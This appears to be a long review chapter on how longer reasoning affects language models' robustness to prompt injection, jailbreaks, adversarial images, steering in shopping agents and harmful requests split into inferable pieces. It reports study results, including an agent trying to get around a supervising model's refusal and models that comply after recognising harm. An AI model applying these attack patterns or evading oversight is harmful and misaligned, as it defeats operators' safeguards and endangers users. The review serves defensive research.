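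Zaremba and colleagues call a task unambiguous if a simple test decides whether the attacker succeeded. On the browsing task, human graders and the automated grader always agreed. On harmful requests, even the human graders often disagreed. Every successful attack on the arithmetic tasks is a mistake by the model, but a success on a rephrased request may only mean that the model and the grader applied the rule differently. Expressivity theory doesn't apply to ambiguous rules, because they don't define a function for the network to compute.

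The office assistant could have both kinds of rule. "Never send a legal department file to an outside address" has little ambiguity, but "Do not disclose confidential matters" doesn't specify whether the assistant may send a summary without names. If an attacker obtains such a summary, the operator may well consider it a leak, but would have to write a clearer rule to fix the problem.

The subject of a request does not determine whether more reasoning helps. The experimenters also combined 60 harmful requests with 35 published jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. These scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. A fixed jailbreak generally leaves the prohibited request in place, but the automated attacker could replace it with a more innocent one.

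### Open-weight models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 models with published weights and up to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When the chain of thought reached its budget, their software ended it and prompted the model for its final answer. If the model stopped reasoning early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

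The prompt injection test used 500 prompts, each with an unrelated question planted in the material. In one, the model had to explain a law against accounting fraud, and the text about the law ended with a question about what books are made of. The prompt included an explicit instruction not to follow any instructions in the material. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 per cent of the planted questions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75 per cent with 16,000.

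The same model also kept a password in its instructions secret about 80 per cent of the time, up from 60. However, longer reasoning brought no clear gain on 450 harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70 per cent of them at every reasoning budget. All these figures count only what the model writes in its final answer, and longer reasoning makes models less robust if an attacker can exploit the reasoning.

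Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to the explicit instructions in their prompts, which a model with more tokens can recognise and apply. They suggest that harmful requests benefit less because they are ambiguous. But the prompts with harmful requests also stated no rule, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. A test in OpenAI's study helps to separate the two explanations. It used unambiguous rules from the company's specification of how its models should behave, and more reasoning helped there too. This suggests that a rule's clarity matters, not only its presence in the prompt.

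The lowest budget may also exaggerate the gain. A hundred tokens can run out before a model has finished restating the task, so some of the improvement may come from letting it finish. Even at the highest budget, QwQ-32B answered about a quarter of the planted questions, although ignoring them takes hardly any computation.

### Shops with their own interests

A more recent paper, *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), tested shopping agents in nine simulated online marketplaces. Each request, such as to buy the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements, had exactly one correct product. Every marketplace had a neutral version and a version that steered buyers towards other products with eight techniques, including sponsored placement, costs that appeared late and claims of scarcity. The steering version did not falsify any facts about the products, and the agent could find all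 of those facts before it paid.

With steering on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the right product in 51.7 per cent of 60 episodes at low effort and 90.0 per cent at high effort. GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7 per cent at low effort to 50.0 per cent at medium, then levelled off at 48.3 per cent at high, one purchase fewer. In the neutral shop, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the right product every time even at low effort, so it could compare the products, and the steering caused its failures at low effort.

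Li and colleagues distinguish steering from an attack because a shop may be pursuing its own interests without trying to compromise the agent. The results are still relevant to explicit rules, since the user states exactly what requirements the purchase must meet and other text pulls the agent away from them.

High effort was not enough in a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the right product there in 90 per cent of neutral episodes but in none of 50 steered ones. In every failed episode it stopped on the first page of results. The experimenters then had the agent write down the user's criteria before it started, and gave it a tool to check before buying whether it had searched enough. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time with both additions and 67 per cent with the checking tool alone. Written advice to search widely and verify the choice raised success only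 to 13 per cent.

The advice did make agents work longer. In the smaller shop, GPT-5.6 Terra, a less capable model, took 1.9 times as many steps with the advice, and its success rate rose from 12 to 30 per cent. With the criteria and the tool together, it took 2.3 times as many steps and succeeded 67 per cent of the time. How the agent used its extra steps therefore mattered more than their number.

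### Newer models and stronger attackers

Effort made much less difference to GPT-5.6 Terra against an attacker trained to break it. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections, first against weaker targets and finally against Terra. The paper then tested this attacker, without further training, on Terra at three effort levels. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on one collection of agent tasks.

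| Effort | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4 | 48.4 |
| Medium | 18.3 | 45.0 |
| High | 17.6 | 43.6 |

On the GitHub tasks in this collection, single attacks succeeded slightly more often at high effort than at low. An attacker trained specifically against high effort might also remove some of the small overall advantage.

Anthropic compared two of its models with reasoning switched on and off in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The attacks came from an automated system by the security company Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts per scenario. These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded without the company's additional detectors for prompt injection:

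| Test | Opus 5, off | Opus 5, on | Sonnet 5, off | Sonnet 5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 84.9 | 90.9 | 40.3 | 19.5 |
| Operating a computer | 3.6 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

Reasoning helped both models operate a computer safely, but the coding results are mixed. Opus 5's are hard to interpret because a safety filter passed many of its coding requests to an older model. The card also corrects an error in earlier cards, which labelled some runs as being without reasoning when the models had used it, so those cards' comparisons of runs with and without reasoning are unreliable.

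In at least one case, reasoning made an explicit attack more effective. *RedPhys* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 400 cases involving images of the physical world. Prompt injection succeeded 54.6 per cent of the time with reasoning off, 66.8 per cent at medium effort and 66.5 per cent at high. Medium and high effort produced outputs of almost the same length, about 2,000 tokens, so the test effectively compares some reasoning with none.

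Developers have meanwhile made large gains through training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to injections in outside material rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of its previous level. OpenAI credits adversarial training with an automated attacker, a method the o1 experiments deliberately left out. In another OpenAI test, a second model refused the agent permission for an action and told it not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 per cent of runs at maximum effort, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

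### Why the depth limit does not explain the gain

The arithmetic tasks are a good test of whether reasoning helps by getting past the single-pass limit, because their complexity is known. Addition and multiplication are in TC0 for numbers of any length. The main text of the o1 study describes two-digit numbers, for which there are only 8,100 pairs, so a table could hold every answer. Some captions mention four digits, but four-digit numbers would not change the complexity class.

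The rule about the markers is equally simple, because a network can tell whether a token lies inside the marked block by finding the nearest marker before it. The attacker's goals are also in TC0, since they require outputting a constant, adding or multiplying. So no theorem about fixed depth implies that a single pass must fail at the task, obey the attacker or confuse the two.

Some MATH problems may differ from simple sums because their solutions can require many dependent steps. Reasoning helped on both, but it should have helped only on the multi-step problems if it protected the models just by adding sequential depth that a single pass cannot provide.

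The shopping results fit this too. A constant-depth circuit can compare every pair of 70 prices at once and pick the lowest. The agent in the large shop failed because it had not opened the other 87 pages, and more depth would not have given it the prices on those pages.

### What a trained model manages in one pass

A practical version of the depth explanation is more plausible, because trained models use much less of their depth than the theoretical constructions do. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 began to make errors on chains of four table lookups. To answer 72 × 77 immediately, the model must recognise the markers, ignore the text between them and multiply. A network that could do each of these in one pass might still fail to combine them.

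The best evidence for this is an exception to the general trend. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by 7, the attack failed at the smallest amounts of reasoning, then succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and finally fell towards zero success. Zaremba and colleagues think that the model at first had too little computation to follow the attacker's pattern. To obey, it had to solve the problem and then multiply the answer by 7, which took more steps than giving the correct answer. A shortage of computation can therefore protect a model from an attack that is hard for the model to carry out. This might also explain the increase in *RedPhys*, though that experiment did not test the cause.

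The soft-token attacks suggest the same conclusion. The models performed worst when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. Answering 42 to a difficult mathematics question requires no calculation, so a model that runs short of computation may give that answer.

But this cannot be the whole explanation, because more reasoning also protected the models in the browsing task, where neither the correct response nor the attacker's required much calculation. The correct answer was on the page, and the attacker wanted a single fixed word.

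### Rereading the rule

A model that reasons in writing can also restate the rule. In one many-shot attack on the problem 66 × 53, the model noted in its chain of thought that the marked block contained a demand for the answer 42. It then recalled the instruction to ignore that block and worked out the correct answer, 3,498. Restating the rule puts another copy of it close to the answer, where it can draw attention away from the hostile text. This may work like the attention boost that Guardieiro and colleagues gave to an operator's rules.

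Another trace shows that restating the rule may not be enough. Under a soft-token attack, the model solved a factoring problem correctly, wrote that it should ignore the marked text and stated that the answer was 259. It then gave 42 as its final answer. The attack had trained the vector to produce this kind of ending after normal reasoning. The model had already written both the rule and the right answer, so it is not clear that more time on either would have helped.

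*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of a stated rule more directly, using models that read images. The experimenters told each model to describe an image without being influenced by the text in it. They also began its answer for it, in a way that obeyed the rule. An attacker then adjusted the pixels to try to make the model continue with an insult. The experimenters measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the insult is less likely.

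After 300 steps, this loss was 21.1 with the rule and 12.4 without it in a model trained extensively on attacked images. In a model with less of this training, the rule made almost no difference (7.2 with it and 7.0 without). In an ordinary model, the attack succeeded despite the rule. These are averages of only two runs, but they suggest that a rule protects a model only if the model can still follow instructions on the altered input. Repeating the rule several times made the most robust model even harder to break.

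### Correcting mistakes

Longer reasoning also gives a model a chance to notice an error. In the shopping experiment, Li and colleagues found 23 episodes in which an agent had seen the right product but rejected it because it had misread or forgotten a fact. Most often, it had confused the listed price with the full price. These episodes came from 19 combinations of model, task and condition. In 13 of them, the agent got the fact right in another run and succeeded, so it was capable of the correct choice and might have made it after a second look.

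If errors vary like this from run to run, an operator could remove many of them without a longer chain of thought by taking a majority vote over several short answers. If an attack has a 30 per cent chance of making each answer wrong, independently of the others, the majority of 11 answers would be wrong only about 8 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, voting makes matters worse, because the majority would be wrong about 92 per cent of the time.

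Counting votes adds only constant depth, so comparing voting with one long chain would help show whether sequential reasoning matters. Wu and colleagues note that the effect of such parallel methods on robustness remains largely unexplored. Another useful control would be to replace the reasoning with filler of the same length, which adds parallel computation but gives the model no chance to restate the rule or correct itself. Raising the reasoning effort, as the existing experiments do, increases sequential computation, parallel computation and the chance to restate the rule or self-correct all at once.

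### Four conditions

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model has to meet to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate its input into parts, so that it can tell instructions from data and knows which instructions have priority.
2. A specification exists that defines what the model may do and how it should resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows this specification, either because it is in the prompt or because training has taught it.
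4. The model can apply the specification to particular cases, including unusual ones that an adversary has designed.

They claim that more reasoning helps with only the fourth condition, and they don't claim that it guarantees success even there. They compare the model to a judge who has more time to think about a case but cannot rewrite the law. In the arithmetic tasks, the markers separated the attacker's text from the problem and the prompt stated the rule, so the experimenters had largely met the first three conditions. Those conditions aren't guaranteed for an assistant that reads real email, because an attacker can make a planted instruction look like a message from the operator.

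More reasoning can help only a little against altered images. McDonald and colleagues report that such images fooled o1's image-reading version 46 per cent of the time, and 39 per cent of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. They propose that reasoning adds more robustness when a model's training has prepared it for the components of the attacked input.

To test this, they retrained the image-processing part of a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model to resist such alterations. Extra reasoning, which had helped little before the retraining, then made the model significantly more robust. In one example, both versions had to identify a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning and answered correctly, while the original model concluded that the insect had no snout and answered incorrectly.

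## When longer reasoning weakens a rule

Every token of a chain of thought becomes input to all the later ones. This lets a model follow long chains of rules, but a mistake, or an idea planted by an attacker, also stays in the text until the model answers. The proofs about chain of thought leave this risk out because they construct weights that carry out every step correctly, so the model never has to check or undo what it has written.

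Parity shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a model reads 100 bits and writes after each one whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. If every step has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, an error reverses all the later results until a second error reverses them back. The final answer is right with probability

(1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰) / 2 ≈ 0.57

which is little better than guessing, although perfect steps would solve the problem at any length.

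### Planted errors

Real models can correct a mistake in earlier steps, but they differ greatly in how often they do. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked 13 models to finish partial solutions to school mathematics problems, some of which had the result of one equation changed. One solution contained the line 42 + 14 = 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 problems for seven of the models.

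| Model | Correct steps | One wrong equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

Another test kept the equations correct but added a sentence saying that the problem's author believed a false one. Accuracy fell by only 3 points on average, but by 17 for Llama 3.1 8B. The false equation can cause an error even when the model doesn't use it. In one problem, Ministral 8B never used it but reinterpreted the question and answered 60 instead of 45.

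In these tests, the prompt supplied the solution containing the errors, and a model might continue such a solution rather than check it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the models' own reasoning instead. They took problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine of their open-weight models had solved. At five points in each chain of thought, they inserted a wrong step, an invented fact or some other disturbance, and let the model continue eight times. In most settings, the models almost always reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Larger models recovered more often, and early changes did more harm than late ones.

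Expressions of doubt such as "wait" helped the models recover. When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading text could also lengthen the reasoning by more than 200 per cent.

These results are encouraging for errors that a model can find by repeating a calculation. But an attacker may plant a claim that the office assistant cannot check this way, such as that the client consented by telephone. For such claims, the assistant needs a rule about which sources to trust.

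Errors can also make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper on long tasks with very simple steps, calls this self-conditioning. Prompting models to check their work did not fully remove the effect. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns reduced the effect, but this method works only if the task doesn't depend on earlier text, and an assistant that loses its early turns may also lose its rules. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect appeared regardless of model size but disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. In its own experiments, inserted blocks of text caused far more errors in a counter that the model wrote and reread at every step than in the work within each step.

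Whether a longer chain is riskier thus depends on corrections as well as errors. In a simple model, each step has a chance e of taking a correct chain off course and a chance r of bringing a wrong one back. As the chain grows, the chance that it ends off course approaches

e / (e + r)

With e = 1 per cent and r = 20 per cent, the chance of failure never exceeds about 5 per cent, however long the chain. In the parity example, only another accidental error can correct the result, so e equals r and the limit is 50 per cent. If a mistake can never be undone, r is zero and the chance of failure approaches 100 per cent as the chain grows.

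### When the reasoning itself counts

Revealing a secret in text the attacker can read is an irreversible mistake of this kind. The gains from longer hidden reasoning concerned only final answers, but Wu and colleagues also judged the chains of thought of their 12 open-weight models. They counted a failure if the reasoning contained material the model was supposed to withhold or ignore, whatever the final answer.

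By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less robust in all three tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B resisted about 90 per cent of prompt injections with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens but fewer than 20 per cent with 16,000. Its success rate at keeping a password out of its reasoning fell by roughly 60 percentage points. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

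Wu and colleagues explain the trend with a short calculation. If each token has at least a probability p of being harmful, whatever came before it, then a chain of L tokens contains at least one harmful token with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

For p = 0.0001, the chance of at least one lapse is about 1 per cent at 100 tokens, 10 per cent at 1,000 and 80 per cent at 16,000. Even without any assumption about p, this chance cannot fall as a chain gets longer, because extending the chain cannot remove a lapse it already contains.

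However, the measured results do not fit a constant p. A failure rate of 10 per cent at 100 tokens implies a p of about 0.001, at which about 88 per cent of chains would fail by 2,000 tokens and practically all by 16,000. A failure rate of 80 per cent at 16,000 tokens implies an average p of only about 0.0001. The risk per token therefore seems to be higher near the start, perhaps because models begin by restating the prompt, including the planted instruction. Prompts also differ in how likely they are to cause a lapse. The riskiest prompts tend to cause one early, so the chains that remain free of lapses come increasingly from safer prompts.

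Some of these failures may also be part of careful reasoning. For the planted question about what books are made of, the dataset lists "paper" as the target answer. If any mention of the answer counts as a failure, a model fails even when it writes that books are made of paper but that it must ignore the question. One of the password prompts tells the model to grant access if the user enters the right word. A model that writes out the comparison between the user's entry and the password will naturally mention the password, which another instruction forbids it to reveal.

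### Lapses that nobody sees

Wu and colleagues point out that an injection attacker usually wants to control the final answer, so a lapse confined to the reasoning may not help much. But a password or a set of dangerous instructions is useful wherever it appears, provided the attacker can see it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, and some commercial services display it. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, participants got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

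Hidden reasoning can also do harm even if nobody reads it, provided the model can use tools while it reasons. To simulate this, Wu and colleagues told open-weight models that they could call tools within their chain of thought, then gave them material containing instructions to make unsafe calls. Phi-4-reasoning resisted all of these attacks with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but only about 87 per cent with 8,000. The perfect score may be misleading because 100 tokens leave little room to make any call. Measuring how often the model made legitimate calls at each budget would show whether it had resisted the attacks or run out of space.

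If the office assistant considers sending a confidential file and then refuses, its final answer still follows the rule. But if it issues a command that sends the file while reasoning, refusing afterward is too late. An operator can prevent this by having the email software check every command, including those issued during reasoning, before carrying it out.

### Instructions about the form of an answer

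Longer reasoning can also make a model neglect an instruction in its final answer, even without an attacker. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics problems with added instructions, such as avoiding commas or ending with a fixed phrase. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed all its instructions on only 50.7 per cent of the problems. A lack of depth is a poor explanation for these failures, because a short program could check each instruction.

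The models followed instructions less often when their chains of reasoning were longer. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long chain puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. Harder problems also produce longer chains, so the correlation alone does not show that length is the cause. But limiting the length of the reasoning improved instruction-following and reduced accuracy in mathematics somewhat.

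*When Thinking Fails* (2025) found only part of this pattern. Reasoning usually reduced a model's attention to the instructions, more so when it led the model to break them. But the length of the reasoning did not correlate meaningfully with how well the models followed instructions. Reasoning may therefore distract a model from an instruction, but longer reasoning may not make the problem worse.

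### Where a refusal takes shape

The rule to refuse harmful requests comes from training, so the distance between an instruction and the answer cannot explain why a model breaks it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied when refusal becomes fixed in four open-weight models. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. If refusal had been fixed before the reasoning began, the choice of chain would not have affected whether a model refused.

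Answers that shared a chain of reasoning were much more alike than answers from different chains, so the reasoning affects whether a model refuses. For GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the chain made the outcome almost certain, although this model refused most of the requests anyway.

The researchers then examined 32 requests per model for which different chains led to different outcomes. They cut each chain after every sentence and generated the rest ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome. In one case, one opening led to a refusal in all 15 continuations, while another with nearly the same meaning led to almost complete compliance. The effects were broadly similar in a second model that had learned from the same larger model. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, the outcome was settled gradually over the whole chain.

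When the first sentence of the reasoning decides the outcome, the model has little chance to reconsider in the rest of the chain. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model may have learned to imitate deliberation without using it to decide, because it was trained on another model's written reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B was trained specifically to reason about safety policies. But the two models also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The 32 requests are also unusual by design, so they do not show how often the first sentence decides the outcome in other cases.

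### The drop at the end of reasoning

A model can also recognize throughout its reasoning that a request is harmful and then comply. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal vectors whether the model would refuse, then applied it to every token of the model's reasoning about harmful requests. In models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal rose and stayed high until the last few tokens, which are fixed formatting tokens that close the reasoning. There it dropped sharply. Models that refused reliably showed little or no drop.

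Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and the models more likely to refuse. This is fairly direct evidence that, in these models, further reasoning weakened a trained rule. Researchers have also found that long reasoning about unrelated matters can weaken a model's tendency to refuse.

It is less clear that, until the last moment, the models were going to refuse. The classifier learned from refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect a harmful subject rather than an approaching refusal. A high score would then mean only that the model had identified the request as harmful.

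The interventions are stronger evidence that something suppresses refusal at the end. Yin and colleagues identified the attention heads that lowered the refusal score most at the closing tokens. Switching off about 3 per cent of the heads cut the success rate of attacks to below 10 per cent. They caution that switching off heads can harm other abilities and that models may partly compensate for the loss. Adversarial suffixes also act largely through formatting tokens, specifically those just before the answer.

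Additional training was a more practical remedy. The researchers selected the 700 safety examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. Training on these reduced the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 32 to 5 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 31 to 3 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter model. The training added no layers, so a lack of layers had not caused the earlier failures to refuse.

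### A bound on how changes spread

These experiments leave open whether there is a general law relating the length of reasoning to robustness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, propose one. They treat reasoning as a repeated function f(h, x), where x is the input and h is the state left by the previous step. The first step starts from a state of zero. They assume that f has constants γ and C such that

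change in output ≤ γ × (change in state) + C × (change in input)

This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how strongly a function can react to a change. They assume that γ is less than 1, so each step shrinks differences inherited from the last one. But the altered input enters again at every step and adds a new difference of up to C times its size. Their theorem states that after K steps, the output has changed by at most

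(Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K) / (1 − γ)) × (change in input)

where A is the largest possible ratio between the change in the first step's output and the change in the input.

Under Wang and colleagues' own definitions, this bound rises as K grows, although they conclude that it falls and that longer reasoning therefore reduces the effect of a change to the input. The original and altered inputs start from the same zero state, so their first outputs can differ only because of the input. The Lipschitz condition then makes A at most C. Since C/(1 − γ) is larger than C when γ is between 0 and 1, the bound rises towards C/(1 − γ).

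The proof in their appendix does not rescue the conclusion. It correctly derives a bound that contains the difference between the starting states, which is zero. The next line replaces this with the difference after the first step. The inequality remains true, because the replacement only makes the bound looser, but the bound rises with or without it. For A = C = 1 and γ = 0.5, the values are:

| Steps | Bound as printed | Bound without the replacement |
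|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.75 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2 |

The bound would decrease with length only if A were larger than C/(1 − γ), which the definitions rule out. For the function f(h, x) = 0.5h + x, which satisfies the assumptions, the effect of a change even grows with length. Changing its input by 1 changes the output by 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and almost 2 after many.

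Wang and colleagues also conclude that even endless reasoning cannot remove the effect of a changed input, because their upper bound never reaches zero. Proving this would require a lower bound, since an upper bound only limits how large the effect can be. For example, a model that answers "refuse" to every input satisfies the same condition with C = 1 and γ = 0.5. Its bound also approaches 2, even though its answer never changes.

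Real models probably don't meet the assumption about γ. Wang and colleagues estimated γ by treating their upper bound as the exact size of the change, and got values from 0.014 to 0.896. Their estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.476 on one set of questions and 0.014 on another, but a true Lipschitz constant is a single value that holds for every input. Written reasoning also consists of separate tokens. If two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch the choice, so the next state may change abruptly.

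### Measured consistency

In the same paper's experiments, answers did vary less when the reasoning had more steps. Wang and colleagues tested four models on three sets of difficult questions, with 11 to 29 differently worded prompts for each model and set. They scored how much the answers to each question differed, from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different). If eight of 16 prompts produce one answer and the other eight produce another, the score is 0.25. On mathematics problems, the average score ranged from 0.475 for Llama 2 7B to 0.097 for Qwen3 8B.

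The score generally fell as the number of steps increased. When the experimenters asked for between 1 and 16 steps, it fell at first and then levelled off. However, the main results combine all four models, and the two that specialise in long reasoning were also the most consistent overall. Some of the decline may therefore reflect differences between models rather than the extra steps. The models also did not always write the requested number of steps, so the experimenters sorted the answers by the number actually written. That number may depend on how difficult the question was.

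Consistency is also different from following a rule. Accuracy did not necessarily rise with the number of steps, and the varied prompts were meant to improve the models' answers, not to attack the models. If an attacker made a model answer 42 under every prompt, its score would be 0, the best possible. And if an email changes from "the client has consented" to "the client has not consented", the office assistant should change its answer, however long it reasons.

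## Prohibited requests that must be inferred

A rule can depend on a fact that the prompt never states. Suppose an office assistant must not send legal department files to anyone outside the firm. One email says that file 12 came from the legal department, another says that Ms Reed works at a different firm, and a user asks the assistant to send file 12 to Ms Reed. The assistant has to combine the two emails with the request to infer that sending the file would break the rule, and then refuse.

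In forward chaining, working out what a request amounts to and deciding to refuse it are the same kind of step, because the rule that derives "refuse" is another Horn rule. But a trained model may learn them separately. It learns to combine facts from all kinds of text, whereas *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (Chen, Zi and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety training usually pairs an openly harmful request directly with a refusal. A model could therefore work out what a request amounts to and still carry it out.

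### One request in four forms

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models for this weakness. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and put each one into four forms:

- Stated: the prompt contains the request word for word.
- Two parts: the prompt contains two pieces of information, and each lacks what the other supplies.
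- Chain: there are three pieces, and each builds on the one before.
- Unstated link: there are four pieces, and the model has to supply a concept that the prompt only implies before it can connect them.

Every prompt ended with the same neutral instruction to combine the inserted pieces of information. The pieces appeared either alone or scattered through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books. A small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, wrote the pieces and scored the answers from 1 to 5. An answer counted as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning it fulfilled the original request. The table gives the average percentage of safe responses.

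| Added text | Stated | Two parts | Chain | Unstated link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 54 | 52 |
| 16,000 tokens | 96 | 46 | 43 | 40 |
| 64,000 tokens | 95 | 45 | 41 | 40 |

The models differed greatly. All of them scored 100 per cent on stated requests without added text, so the next table omits that column.

| Model | Two parts, no added text | Chain, no added text | Unstated link, no added text | Stated, 64,000 | Two parts, 64,000 | Chain, 64,000 | Unstated link, 64,000 |
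|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 76 | 92 | 100 | 82 | 75 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 69 | 74 | 100 | 79 | 78 | 56 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 91 | 90 | 93 | 98 | 44 | 39 | 37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40 | 38 | 29 | 92 | 32 | 27 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | 30 | 28 | 96 | 16 | 17 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33 | 30 | 18 | 55 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

More capable models were not reliably safer, which was the main point of the paper's first version, *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?* Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest scores of the 15 models on a public mathematics leaderboard but were among the least safe. GPT-oss-20b had the second-lowest mathematics score but was much safer than either.

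### Testing the depth explanation

Most of the fall in the safe rate occurs when the request is first split into two parts. Without added text, the rate drops from 100 to 60 per cent at that step, then to 54 and 52 per cent for the next two forms. If each step of inference had reduced it by the same proportion, those last two figures would be 36 and 22 per cent. The first step accounts for 40 of the 48 points lost between the stated form and the unstated link, and for 50 of the 55 lost at 64,000 tokens.

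The safe rate fell at both later stages, from two parts to chain and from chain to unstated link, in only seven of the 15 models. This was true without added text and at 64,000 tokens. If the order of the three forms made no difference, two or three models would be expected to show this pattern, so the extra inference may have had some effect.

The scoring is also evidence against a simple shortage of computation as the explanation. A model that cannot connect the pieces will usually give a useless answer, which is scored as safe, so running out of computation at that stage should raise the safe rate. However, a model might relay the pieces one after another without inferring what they mean together, and a judge given the original request might accept the list as fulfilling it.

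To check whether models could connect the pieces, Fu and colleagues gave three of them harmless requests in the same forms. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash worked out 95 to 100 per cent of the harmless requests that it had to piece together, but responded safely to only 2 to 14 per cent of the harmful ones. GPT-oss-120b and GPT-oss-20b did equally well on the harmless requests and responded safely to between 37 and 53 per cent of the harmful ones. The harmless requests don't require any judgement about harm, so a model might still have enough computation to infer a harmful request but too little left to judge it.

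GPT-oss-120b's safe rate hardly changed when the researchers moved the pieces between the beginning, middle and end of the text, although language models often overlook material in the middle of a long text. The distance between the pieces did affect its safe rate, which was 86 per cent when they were side by side and 68 per cent when they were spread over a quarter of the text or all of it. Each arrangement required the same inference, so the number of steps cannot explain the difference. GPT-oss-20b's safe rate was between 72 and 74 per cent for all three arrangements.

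The single-pass limit applies most directly to models such as GPT-4.1 that do not reason in writing before they answer. To refuse outright, such a model has to recognise the harm before it writes its first word. Without added text, GPT-4.1's safe rates were 27 per cent for two parts, 27 for the chain and 17 for the unstated link. When Fu and colleagues added an instruction to consider whether the combined information could do harm, its average safe rate over these forms and all context lengths rose from 20 to 76 per cent. The instruction added no layers to the model, but it may have led the model to write an assessment before answering.

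The same instruction raised GPT-oss-20b from 68 to 97 per cent and GPT-5.2 from 78 to 99. It also made GPT-5.2 refuse 13 per cent of a set of harmless but sensitive requests, up from 2. GPT-4.1 refused slightly fewer of these, so its gain did not come from refusing more requests of every kind.

### What extra reasoning changed

More reasoning effort helped, as it did in many of the experiments on explicit rules. The table gives GPT-oss-120b's average percentage of safe responses over the three forms that require inference.

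| Added text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 91 | 92 |
| 64,000 tokens | 12 | 40 | 63 |

At low effort, the safe rate generally fell as the forms required more inference, and extra effort helped most with the hardest forms. This is the study's best evidence for a shortage of computation. Fu and colleagues suggest that inferring the request and recognising its harm may compete for a limited reasoning budget.

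The gains would also make sense if refusal depended on explicit wording. A model that reasons for longer is more likely to write out the implied request in its chain of thought, and this is the kind of statement it has learned to refuse. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could make the model write the inferred request in one sentence and then answer without further reasoning.

Fu and colleagues also classified the reasoning of GPT-oss-20b in contexts of 16,000 tokens. At low effort, 7 per cent of its responses were safe, 73 per cent combined the pieces without recognising the harm, and 20 per cent gave a warning but complied anyway. At high effort, the figures were 76, 13 and 10 per cent. Extra reasoning therefore seems to have helped mainly with recognising harm. Among the unsafe responses, the share that gave a warning but still broke the rule rose from about 22 per cent at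 low effort to about 43 per cent at high effort.

### Recognising harm without refusing

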